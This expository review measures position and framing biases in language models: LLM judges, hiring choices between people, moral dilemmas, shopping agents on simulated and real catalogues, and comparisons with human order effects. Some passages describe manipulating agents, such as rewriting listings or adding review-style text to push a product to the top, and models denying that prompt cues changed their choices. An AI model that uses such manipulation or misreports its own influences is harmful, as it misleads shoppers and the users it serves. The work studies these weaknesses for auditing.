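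Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from both orders instead of declaring ties, and treated the majority verdict of three human annotators as correct. GPT-4 agreed with that verdict on 60.9% of questions when judging six times in one order, and on 62.5% when judging three times in each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. There were 80 questions, so these gains amount to between one and three questions. In a single call, having the judge explain before scoring raised agreement from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT.

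They also sent the 20% of questions with the most mixed verdicts to the annotators, which raised GPT-4's agreement from 62.5% to 73.8%. Much of this gain was automatic, because the annotators' majority verdict also defined the correct answer. Replacing a random fifth of the verdicts would have added 7.5 points. The actual gain of 11.3 points suggests that mixed verdicts help locate errors.

A judge's probabilities can give a more precise result than a tie. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) takes the lower of the two probabilities that each verdict receives across the two orders, then rescales these values to add up to 100%. Suppose a judge gives answer X 0.7, answer Y 0.2 and "similar" 0.1 when X is first, and X 0.3, Y 0.6 and "similar" 0.1 when Y is first. The lower values are 0.3 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.1 for "similar", which rescale to 50%, 33% and 17%. The tie rule would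 discard this slight preference for X.

*DIAL* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model can also include a term for the advantage an answer gets from its position. That advantage changed direction between the school texts and the essays, so an estimate from one task may not suit another.

### Choosing between people

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the American think tank Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people. Each person's profile gave facts relevant to the decision. Some decisions were favourable to the person chosen, such as a promotion, a university place or a loan. Others were unfavourable, such as a layoff, an eviction or blame for a failed project.

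The main purpose was to measure the effects of gender and ethnicity. To isolate gender, Rozado had the models judge the same profiles again with the genders swapped. In favourable decisions, most models chose women slightly more often than men. Differences between ethnic groups were very small.

In most models, the person listed first was "considerably more likely" to be chosen in favourable decisions (Manhattan Institute, 2026). An earlier experiment with CVs, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, also found a substantial bias towards the first candidate in most models. When neutral labels replaced the names, several models also slightly preferred "Candidate A".

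In unfavourable decisions, the models chose men and women about equally often, and ethnic groups at similar rates. This balance does not show whether order mattered, because a model that always laid off the first-listed person would also lay off men and women equally often if each came first equally often. Rozado's summary describes the preference for the first-listed person only in favourable decisions. If the models also tend to pick the first-listed person in unfavourable ones, being listed first would bring more layoffs as well as more promotions.

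In hiring, whether a model favours the candidate named first can depend on how strong the candidates are. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested models on pairs of résumés at four levels of quality. Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate in the top two levels and the second in the bottom two. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first only in the top level. A test that used only strong applicants would have missed this change.

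An employer could randomize the order so that every applicant has the same chance of being listed first. No group then gains from position on average, but each applicant's outcome can still depend on where they happen to be listed. Suppose a model picks the better of two applicants 90% of the time when that person is listed first and 60% of the time when they are listed second. With random order, the better applicant is chosen 75% of the time overall, but being listed second raises their risk of rejection from 10% to 40%.

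Position bias leaves the result to chance, as an open lottery between equally good applicants does. But it can also reject the better applicant, and the people involved may not know about it. If the employer lists applicants alphabetically, the bias favors the same people every time.

Judging each pair in both orders identifies the cases where the verdict changes with the order, but does not settle them. A ranking of models can count these cases as ties, but an employer filling one job has to choose one applicant. When the two verdicts disagree, the employer needs a person to decide or an open lottery.

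### Driving dilemmas with new labels

Moral dilemmas are another kind of paired choice in which neither option is clearly better. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to language models in 2024 and found that some of the models' preferences matched people's, such as saving humans rather than pets.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated this test with Llama 2 7B and obtained almost the same preferences as Takemoto had for that model. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's preferences reversed.

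The data partly caused this. Case 1 spared the older people in 76% of the dilemmas about age and the pets in 75% of those about species. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor old people over young ones and pets over humans, and one that always chose the second option would appear to favor the opposite. With the new labels, nearly all of Llama 2's valid answers were "(B)".

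Oh and Demberg then generated 50,000 new dilemmas in which each attribute appeared about equally often in Case 1 and Case 2. Two versions of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 at least 95% of the time, so they now showed almost no preference on many attributes. The table shows how often four other models changed their choice when only the presentation changed, and how often they were right when one option simply killed people and the other spared them.

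| Model | New labels, (A) and (B) | Labels swapped, texts in place | Texts swapped, labels in place | Correct when the choice is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 65.0% | 51.7% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 10.0% | 78.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 36.7% | 19.3% | 99.7% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that Mistral prefers a particular label, but its results better fit a preference for a position. Mistral usually chose the same text when only the labels were swapped, and usually switched to the other text when the texts changed places. Llama 3.1 70B had more trouble with swapped labels, which put "Case 2" before "Case 1". Oh and Demberg suspect that this order is rare in training data.

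They used a temperature of 0.6 and did not report repeated runs of identical prompts, so some of these changes are random variation between runs. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding only a separator between the instructions and the dilemma changed 10.9% of choices. Random variation probably accounts for no more than about that much, so roughly nine percentage points are probably due to the new labels.

Only 12.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices stayed the same under all 16 versions of the prompt. Oh and Demberg take such results as evidence that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas. The results also fit a weaker explanation, that the models had only slight preferences between the options. The same 70B model was almost always right when the choice was clear. Similarly, order did not affect models' choices between portfolios when one portfolio was better in every respect.

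### The same cue for each option in turn

Swapping two options moves the cue "listed first" from one to the other. Blandfort and colleagues do the same with sentences that favour an option, such as "I personally would prefer to save [group A]." For each choice, they run the prompt without a cue, with a cue for option A, and with the same cue for option B. Unlike a structural cue such as position, a sentence of this kind can be a legitimate reason to choose differently.

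The experiments covered five model families and three sets of choices. In the triage task, the model chooses which of two groups of people to save. BBQ contains questions about social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas contains everyday moral problems. A condition is one combination of a model, a type of choice and a type of cue. It counts as neutral if the model's choices without a cue don't differ detectably from 50%.

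| Test | Average shift with a cue | Shift between identical runs | Neutral conditions with unequal responses | Significant effects that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 44.4% | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 8.8% | 0.2% |

An average can hide these shifts. In one BBQ condition, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose one group 47% of the time. Adding a sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour moved this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named. The average of the two is 48.5%, almost the same as without the sentence.

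A model that chooses evenly between two groups without a cue can still respond more strongly to a cue for one group than to a cue for the other. For example, two models might each choose group A half the time without a cue. The first chooses A 70% of the time with a cue for A and 30% with a cue for B, so it responds equally to both. The second chooses A 90% of the time with a cue for A but stays at 50% with a cue for B. About 40% of the neutral conditions in triage and BBQ had unequal responses of this kind. After correction for the large number of tests, the shares were 43.0% in triage and 28.6% in BBQ.

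Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. When DeepSeek with reasoning had to save either five young people or six old people, it chose the old people by default. A cue in favour of the old led it to save the young in six of eight runs. Such reversals made up about three quarters of GPT-5.2's significant effects in triage and BBQ when its reasoning was off. When cues backfired in other configurations, the written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, so a model may overcorrect when a prompt seems to push it towards discrimination.

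Asking the model does not reliably reveal the influence. Blandfort and colleagues asked a sample of models afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the choice. In 78% of trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. Some of these denials may be correct, because a shift in the choice rate does not show which choices the cue changed.

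In triage, reasoning reduced the effect of emotional appeals, role-play and statements of the user's preference by an average of 65%. But in both triage and BBQ, it more than tripled the effect of three worked examples that all favoured the same group. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule for the task.

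## Products on a shopping page

A shopping agent is a program in which a language model finds, compares and sometimes buys products for a user. It often has to choose from many similar products, each with a row and column on the web page as well as a place in a sequence. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* to measure how much a product's position on the page affects the agent's choice.

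### Eight products in a shuffled grid

Each page of the shop shows eight Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person, and it must explain its reasoning before it adds a product to the cart. It cannot open other pages, so it must choose based on what the screenshot shows.

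Allouah and colleagues generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product. On each page they shuffled the products, slightly changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because each product was equally likely to appear in any position, an advantage for the top row can't be due to better products appearing there.

They then fitted a conditional logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to several. Each product gets a score:

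score = row + column + labels + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + product constant

The chance that the agent picks a product is *e*^score for that product, divided by the sum of *e*^score over all eight. The product constant accounts for anything that makes one stapler more attractive than another on every page, such as its brand. The table shows how often the agent would pick each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the fitted scores. Without position bias, every figure would be 12.5%.

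| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favour the top row, but they favour different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favours the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. The best position a shop can give or sell to a product therefore depends on which model the customer uses.

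The fitted scores also show how large a price increase would offset a move to a better row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to its score, and multiplying its price by *k* subtracts 1.623 × ln *k*. The two effects cancel when *k* = *e*^(1.224 ÷ 1.623), or about 2.1, so a product moved to the top row could cost about twice as much and be as attractive to the model as before. The multiple is 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 are probably extrapolations, since the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to alter the market fundamentally.

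Every agent had to explain its choice before making it, and the effect still appeared. A small advantage did not always decide the choice either. In a separate test, the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better listing 28.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 failed 15.1% of the time. The agents may have misread some screenshots, but otherwise only position and chance could have led them to another listing. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, by contrast, order never decided the choice when one option was better in both respects.

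### Telling the agent to ignore position

Search pages usually put the best match first, and the standard prompt did not say that the order was random, so an agent that favoured the first product could have been making a sensible guess. That would explain why GPT-4.1 preferred the top left corner, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 chose that corner less often than any other place in the top row, or why Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products on the right. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release reversed that preference.

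Allouah and colleagues also told the agents to ignore position, but products at the top of the page kept their advantage. Similarly, GPT-4 had favoured the first answer even when Wang and colleagues told it not to let order affect its scores. When also told to prioritize price, the shopping agents responded much more to price and less to the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained. Prompts seem to change the weight an agent gives to a product's attributes more easily than they remove the effect of position.

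Position still mattered when the agents received the products as a plain-text list in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, instead of as screenshots, so the screenshots are not the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much here either.

### What the first place is worth

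Earlier shopping experiments, such as those with the ABxLab framework, mostly report how much a cue changes the rate at which an agent chooses a product. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so it may not show differences between strong cues. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), GPT-4o chose between two products with the same price, rating and specifications. It picked the one described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers in 100% of trials. It also picked a product 99% of the time when the only addition was a sentence about a serial number printed on the housing. By this measure, the two sentences are almost equally persuasive.

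To separate them, Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of the product with the added sentence in steps, up to 26% above the other. The sentence's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses that product half the time. GPT-4o chose the product with the best-seller sentence more than half the time at a 12% premium and less than half the time at 18%. Interpolating linearly between these results gives a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $17 on a pair of $130 headphones. The serial-number sentence had a price-equivalent of only 2.0%.

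The main audit covers 113,472 trials with seven models. It uses six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, with 24 trials for each pair at each price. The added sentence appears equally often on each product and in each place.

Buecheler and colleagues measured the effect of first place in the same way, as a price difference, using two identical products with no added sentence. At equal prices, every model chose the first product nearly every time. When one product cost 2% more, GPT-4o chose it in 2% of all trials, so it chose it in at most 4% of the trials where it came first. If the rate falls in a straight line from 100% at equal prices to 4% at a 2% premium, it reaches the 50% threshold at a premium of about 1%, which matches the published figure. The smallest premium in the published results is 2%, so the real threshold could be anywhere between zero and 2%.

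| Model | Price-equivalent of first place | On a $130 product | Chooses the dearer of two identical products at +10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | $1.30 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | $1.60 | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | $2.50 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | $4.20 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | $18.20 | 35% |
| Nova Micro | over 80% | over $104 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | over $104 | 50% |

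A price-equivalent depends on how strongly a cue attracts the model and how strongly the model reacts to price. All seven models strongly preferred the first product at equal prices, so the differences in the table come mainly from their reactions to price. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B have figures of over 80% because they barely reacted to price, not because first place attracted them many times more than it attracted GPT-4o.

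The first product was always the "Left" option, so the experiment can't separate position bias from a preference for the word "Left".

Being listed first also matters less when the model has other grounds for choosing. GPT-4o picked the first option in 56.3% of all headphone trials, which included added sentences and price differences. The share was about 65% when the added sentences were worth less than 3% of the price, and nearly 100% when the products were identical and equally priced. The overall figure therefore greatly understates the effect of order on choices between near-identical products.

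When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between pairs of products, being listed first offset a price increase of about 1%. In a simulated shop, being in the top row offset a doubling of price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. How much the products differed partly explains this gap. The paired products differed only in price, so a difference of 2% was enough for GPT-4o to reject the more expensive one almost every time. The products in the shop also differed in brand, rating and review count, and a 10% price increase reduced a product's odds of being chosen by Claude Sonnet 4 by only about 14%. The models and page layouts differed too. Each estimate therefore applies only to the kind of choice in which it was measured.

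The order of the products also changes how much a seller's claim affects the model's choice. For GPT-4o, the best-seller sentence had a price-equivalent of 16.2% when it was on the first product and 10.1% when it was on the second. On $130 headphones, it would offset about $21 in the first position and $13 in the second.

### Screenshots and Jev

In a separate test, Buecheler and colleagues showed a vision model both products side by side in one image. When the prices were equal, the model chose the first product in 100% of trials. When one product cost 30% more, it still chose the first in 78% of trials. The more expensive product came first half the time, so a model that always bought the cheaper one would have chosen the first product in 50% of trials. If the model always chose the first product when it was cheaper, it also chose the first product in 56% of the trials where that product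 was more expensive.

The experiment was meant to measure how much a more attractive product photograph affects the model's choices, but the position bias hid any preference between the photographs. When the model rated images one at a time, it scored the improved photographs slightly higher, so it could detect the difference.

Jev, the decision model described earlier, also favored the first option. When identical products had equal prices, it picked the first in every trial. Across all headphone trials, it picked the first option 60.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for GPT-4o. It was as sensitive to price as GPT-4o, and when one of two identical products cost 10% more, it never chose the more expensive one.

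Most of the sentences that changed GPT-4o's choices had little effect on Jev's. A recommendation by experts offset a price premium of 19.8% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for Jev. Only the strongest claim, that the product was a number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers, had a large effect on Jev, offsetting a premium of 15.4%. That effect depended on order. Jev still chose the product with the claim at the highest premium tested when it was listed first, but only up to a premium of 4.2% when it was listed second.

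The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim also depended on the format of the request. When Jev received the same two products as structured data instead of ordinary text, the price-equivalent rose from 2.0% to 10.8% for headphones, and from 1.6% to more than 26% for coffee machines. A figure measured with one format may therefore be a poor guide for a shop that uses another.

### The same facts in different words

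In three of the tests, the sentences shown with the two products stated the same figure in different forms. The table gives the premium GPT-4o would accept for the product with the first wording.

| First wording | Second wording | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by 25% of shoppers | Chosen by 1 in 4 shoppers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rated 4.8 out of 5 | Rated 9.6 out of 10 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
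| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 1 out of 10 buyers returns it | 22.3% | over 26% |

GPT-4o did not respond to changes in how a number was written, but it responded strongly when the wording changed from how many customers keep a product to how many return it. Buecheler and colleagues conclude that it responds to the form of a statement and not to its information, which goes further than the result supports. The two sentences imply the same return rate, but sellers seldom advertise their returns, so a reader could take the sentence about returns as a warning. Sher and McKenzie describe this kind of inference from a speaker's choice of words.

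The 22.3% mainly reflects GPT-4o's weak reaction to price in that comparison, rather than a strong preference for the "keep" wording. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with that wording in only 72% of trials, compared with 95% for a product with "Only a few left in stock", which had a price-equivalent of 1.6%. Each percentage point of premium lowered the log-odds of choosing the more expensive product by about 1.1 with no added sentences, but by only about 0.1 with the two return-rate sentences. A modest preference was therefore enough to offset a large premium.

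Other models reacted differently to the same pair of sentences. The wording was worth 9.3% to Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.6% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.6% to GPT-4o mini and nothing to Llama 3.3 70B. Jev's figure was also zero, but it chose the first product in every trial at equal prices, so the test would have missed any preference too weak to overcome first place. Number format did affect Jev, which chose the headphones rated "4.8 out of 5" over those rated "9.6 out of 10" in only 21% of trials.

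Shopping agents also read product comparison articles, whose writers choose what to emphasize. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* introduces FramingBench, which tests 19 techniques from advertising and communication research. The benchmark applies these techniques to documents about products in ten consumer fields while keeping the specifications the same, and records how seven models then rank the products. The rankings of all seven models changed, including GPT-5.4's. The most effective technique put a chosen product in first place in 76% of cases.

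A reviewer's enthusiasm is some evidence that a product is good, so an agent that ranks the product higher isn't necessarily making a mistake, even if the specifications are the same. But a writer can express enthusiasm for any product. Standard defences against hidden instructions and similar attacks did little against these techniques. Cleaning the documents before the model reads them worked better, as did having users state the criteria that matter to them. Stating criteria resembles the instruction to prioritize price, which reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label in the simulated shop.

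### Newer models and a real catalogue

In October 2026 a writer for Search Engine Journal tested three newer models on products from Shopify, a company whose software runs many online stores. For each search he saved the first 20 products that Shopify's catalogue returned. He gave the same list to Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, with only the search words to describe what the shopper wanted.

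For each of eight skincare searches, each model received the product list ten times in the catalogue's order and ten times in reverse. Haiku picked the catalogue's top product 28 times out of 80 when it came first and 11 times out of 80 when it came last. Sonnet's count fell from 15 to 11. Much of the change came from a few searches. All three models almost stopped picking the top mineral sunscreen when it came last, and Haiku and Opus did the same with the top lip balm. The models never mentioned position in their reasons.

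Eight searches are weak evidence, and Sonnet's small overall drop could easily be chance. Reversing the list also moves the other products, so the top product may have been chosen less often partly because another product took first place. Still, the larger experiments also found an effect on some choices and little or none on others.

In six other searches, for products such as coffee beans and backpacks, other information could outweigh rank. Haiku picked the catalogue's top product in 8% of runs, Sonnet in none and Opus in 20%, compared with 5% expected from random choice. Haiku and Sonnet often took the product with the most reviews, including a water bottle listed with 447,221 reviews in the catalogue but 6,537 on the store's own page. Opus usually described its choice as the safe one.

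*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, and found that they followed list order much more closely. Their product rankings largely kept the order in which the search had returned the products, and products at the end of the list almost never reached the top places. Adding text in the style of a review or a line of reasoning to a chosen product's listing moved that product into the top three more than 85% of the time. In both tests, list order had much less influence when the listings gave the model something else to base its choice on.

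A second test, in Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, gives better evidence about order because it shuffled the listings on every run. In November 2026, nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for Christmas presents from ten invented listings. One listing was an implausible bargain, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the usual one. The models bought it in 65% of the runs where it came first and 34% of the others. These figures pool all nine models, so they don't show which ones were affected by order. Order made no difference to Claude Opus, which never bought the bargain in 360 runs.

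### What sellers and platforms control

Sellers write the titles and descriptions and set the prices. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite the description of one product on each page to appeal to the shopping agent. The product's share of choices rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 when it was GPT-4.1 and 4.8 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the rewrites had no detectable effect, but a few raised a product's share by more than 15 points.

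The platform decides the order and layout of the page, awards labels such as "Overall Pick", and chooses which numbers appear with a product. A seller can't change these by rewriting a description. In the simulated shop, the "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

In paid placement, the seller pays the platform to move a product. The "Sponsored" label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product, but a better position can more than make up for this. According to the fitted scores, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row and adding the label would raise its chance of being chosen from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

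An auditor has to test the effects of product descriptions and listing order separately. Comparing descriptions in a fixed order shows a seller which one works best in that position, but it doesn't show how the platform could change choices by reordering the same listings. A platform that runs its own shopping agent may have an interest in that effect.

### When following a search rank is reasonable

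A product's rank is a good reason to prefer it if the rank reflects something that matters to the buyer and that the listing doesn't show. For example, a shop might rank products partly by how often customers return them, but not display the return rates. An agent that favours the first result then uses information it could not otherwise get.

If a product's rank only reflects information already in its listing, a model that also relies on the rank counts the same evidence twice. Shopify's catalogue tends to rank products with more reviews higher, according to Search Engine Journal, and the models in its test could already see the number of reviews. People also have a reason to stop at the first few results, because reading further takes time. That reason applies less to the models in these experiments, which received the whole list at once.

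Payment makes a product's rank less informative. Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (2026) reports that Shopify mixes products that carry a commission into the search results it gives agents. The agent's developer receives 0.3% of the order, and stores can add more. As of 27 October 2026, the scheme was an invitation-only preview. Shopify's documentation did not specify whether a higher commission moves a product up the list, and without knowing this, an agent can't judge how informative a rank is.

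None of these reasons applies when the order is random and the user has told the agent to ignore it, but the models in the simulated shop still favoured the top of the page. A developer who wants an agent to use rank without this bias could shuffle the products before the model sees them and state each one's original rank in its listing. The model could then weigh rank as it does price and rating, and the user could tell it how much rank should count. As with job applicants, shuffling would only keep the same products from benefiting from the position bias every time.

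## People and models given the same lists

The shopping experiments show that order can change what a model buys, but they don't show whether it would affect people as much. Although psychologists and political scientists have measured order effects in people for decades, few studies compare people and models directly. Two that do have reached different conclusions about whether order affects people or models more.

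### Order effects in people

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment from the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Respondents chose the most desirable qualities in a child from a list whose order differed between groups. Krosnick and Alwin predicted that respondents would favour items near the top (primacy), because people who want to save effort often take the first acceptable answer and stop comparing. They also predicted that this effect would be stronger among respondents with less cognitive sophistication. The data confirmed both predictions. List order changed the correlations between answers but had almost no effect on the underlying dimension of parental values.

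The same explanation predicts recency when an interviewer reads the options aloud, because a listener has little time to consider each option before the next one and the last is freshest in memory. However, *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) describes many apparently inconsistent findings of both primacy and recency. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that researchers have found recency in surveys more often than primacy, and that the effects are generally modest.

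In memory experiments, people who study a list of words and then recall them in any order remember the first and last words best. The usual explanation is that they have rehearsed the first words most and still hold the last words in short-term memory. Glanzer and Cunitz (1966) tested this in *Two Storage Mechanisms in Free Recall* by having people count aloud before they recalled the words. After 30 seconds of counting, the last words had lost their advantage but the first words had not.

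Elections show how order affects people's choices when the decision has real consequences. California orders the names on its ballots by a randomly drawn alphabet, and *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used this lottery to measure the effect of being listed first. In general elections, first place had a detectable effect only for minor-party candidates and in nonpartisan races, where it added about three percentage points. In primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates, it gave major-party candidates one to three points. A common explanation is that voters who know little about the candidates take the first acceptable name. Three points can decide a close race, but many of the effects measured in models are much larger.

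### Two products in two browser tabs

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 30 people and 17 models the same 50 pairs of products. The products in each pair belonged to the same category and had fairly similar prices and customer ratings. The models worked as agents in a simulated shop, where they had to visit each product's page in a separate browser tab, take notes and add the better product to the cart. Software called ABxLab edited the pages before the agent received them. In two thirds of the trials, it added a sentence to one page, such as a claim that the product was a best-seller.

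Each model made 1,500 choices between the original pairs, and the 30 people made 50 choices each. The models also chose between other pairs with equal ratings, then chose between those pairs again after ABxLab made the prices equal too. The study's experiments totaled more than 80,000 trials.

The table gives the order effect, which is how many percentage points more likely a product is to win when the agent views it first instead of second. An effect of +4 means the first product wins about 52% of the time, and −50 means it wins about 25% of the time.

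| Chooser | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +23.1 | −3.2 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| o4 Mini | +11.1 | −11.6 | −15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | +7.7 | −6.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +6.1 | −16.2 | −27.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.2 | −2.2 | −12.8 |
| People | +4.0 | – | – |
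| DeepSeek R1 | +2.2 | −25.6 | −17.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −0.3 | −18.6 | −43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −2.0 | −19.4 | −34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.6 | −22.1 | −50.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −21.1 | −29.3 | −50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |

Cherep and colleagues overstate the effect of order when they conclude that the agents' biases exceeded people's on every dimension they measured, with effects of up to 90 points or more. On the original pairs, four of the 17 models had a smaller order effect than people, and only GPT-4.1 Nano came near 90 points. The effect was statistically significant only in GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, and it was not significant in people.

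These estimates are also less precise than you would expect from 1,500 choices. If the choices were independent, GPT-4o Mini's effect of −21.1 points would be about eight standard errors from zero, yet it was not statistically significant. The trials varied the added sentence, the pair and the product that received the sentence, but did not systematically show each pair in both orders. The result therefore depends partly on which products happened to come first, and with only 50 pairs, this has a large effect on the estimate. The human figure has the same weakness.

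The comparison is also difficult because the human figure is an average over 30 people. If some leaned towards the first product and others towards the second, their leanings would largely cancel out. The average over the 17 models is +4.7 points, almost the same as for people, even though individual models range from −35.4 to +88.8. A fair comparison would need the spread of order effects among the 30 people. Fifty choices per person would be enough to detect someone as extreme as GPT-4.1 Nano, but not someone with a lean of 10 points.

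Most of the models also ran at a temperature of 0.1, which may widen the gap between them and people by exaggerating slight preferences.

When ratings and prices were equal, the median size of the order effect across models, ignoring direction, rose from 10 points to 27. Thirteen models had a significant effect, and all of these except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product they viewed second. This fits the earlier finding that order matters most when nothing else separates the options. But people never saw the matched pairs, so the experiment has no human result for the condition in which order affected models most.

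Other research suggests that order can also have a large effect on people's choices in such cases. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Mantonakis and colleagues, who found a primacy effect of around 30% when people chose between two samples of wine. The tasters did not know that both samples were the same wine.

The agents may have favoured the second product partly because they were using a browser. After reading the second page, an agent can add that product to the cart immediately, but to choose the first product it has to go back to the earlier tab. The agents were also instructed to avoid unnecessary actions. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, since it favoured the second product in these matched pairs but nearly always took the first of two identical products in the price-equivalent audit, where both descriptions were in one prompt.

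### Forty-eight song titles

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found stronger position bias in people than in most models. They based their study on Music Lab, a 2006 online experiment in which people sampled and downloaded songs by unknown bands. They mainly tested whether agents follow the recommendations of earlier agents, and most models did so more than people had.

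In some conditions the most popular songs were at the top of the list, so an agent that favoured the top would appear to be influenced by popularity. To check for this position bias, Hashemi and colleagues examined a condition without popularity counts. Each agent received 48 song titles in a new random order and chose four songs to read the lyrics of. With 1,440 agents per model, a model with no position bias would choose each position about 120 times.

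Most of the 13 models chose about equally often from every position. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early positions, and the people in Music Lab preferred them much more strongly. Hashemi and colleagues present this comparison in a chart without summary figures, so they do not give the size of the difference.

| | Product pairs | Song titles |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 2 | 48 |
| Task | Buy the better product | Choose songs to sample |
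| Material for people | The same products | Different songs, with audio |
| Measure | Difference between first and second | Share of choices at each position |
| People | +4 points, not significant | Strong preference for early positions |
| Models | From −35 to +89 points | Nearly even in most models |

Both studies tested GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the selection of models can't fully explain why their results differ. GPT-4o mini leaned in opposite directions, towards the second product in one study and towards the early song titles in the other.

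List length probably explains much of the human result. Reading two product descriptions takes little effort, but someone looking for a few songs has good reason to stop before the 48th title. Hashemi and colleagues similarly point to people's limited cognitive resources. Models have no comparable reason to stop early, either here or with search results.

The models may also have had stronger preferences among the songs. Without popularity counts, their recommendations were spread much less evenly across songs than people's downloads. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song is equally popular and approaches 1 when one song gets all the recommendations or downloads, averaged 0.45 for the models and 0.19 for people. If a model favors certain titles regardless of their position, order has less influence on its choices. This evidence is indirect, because the models made their recommendations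 after reading the lyrics, and Music Lab used different songs.

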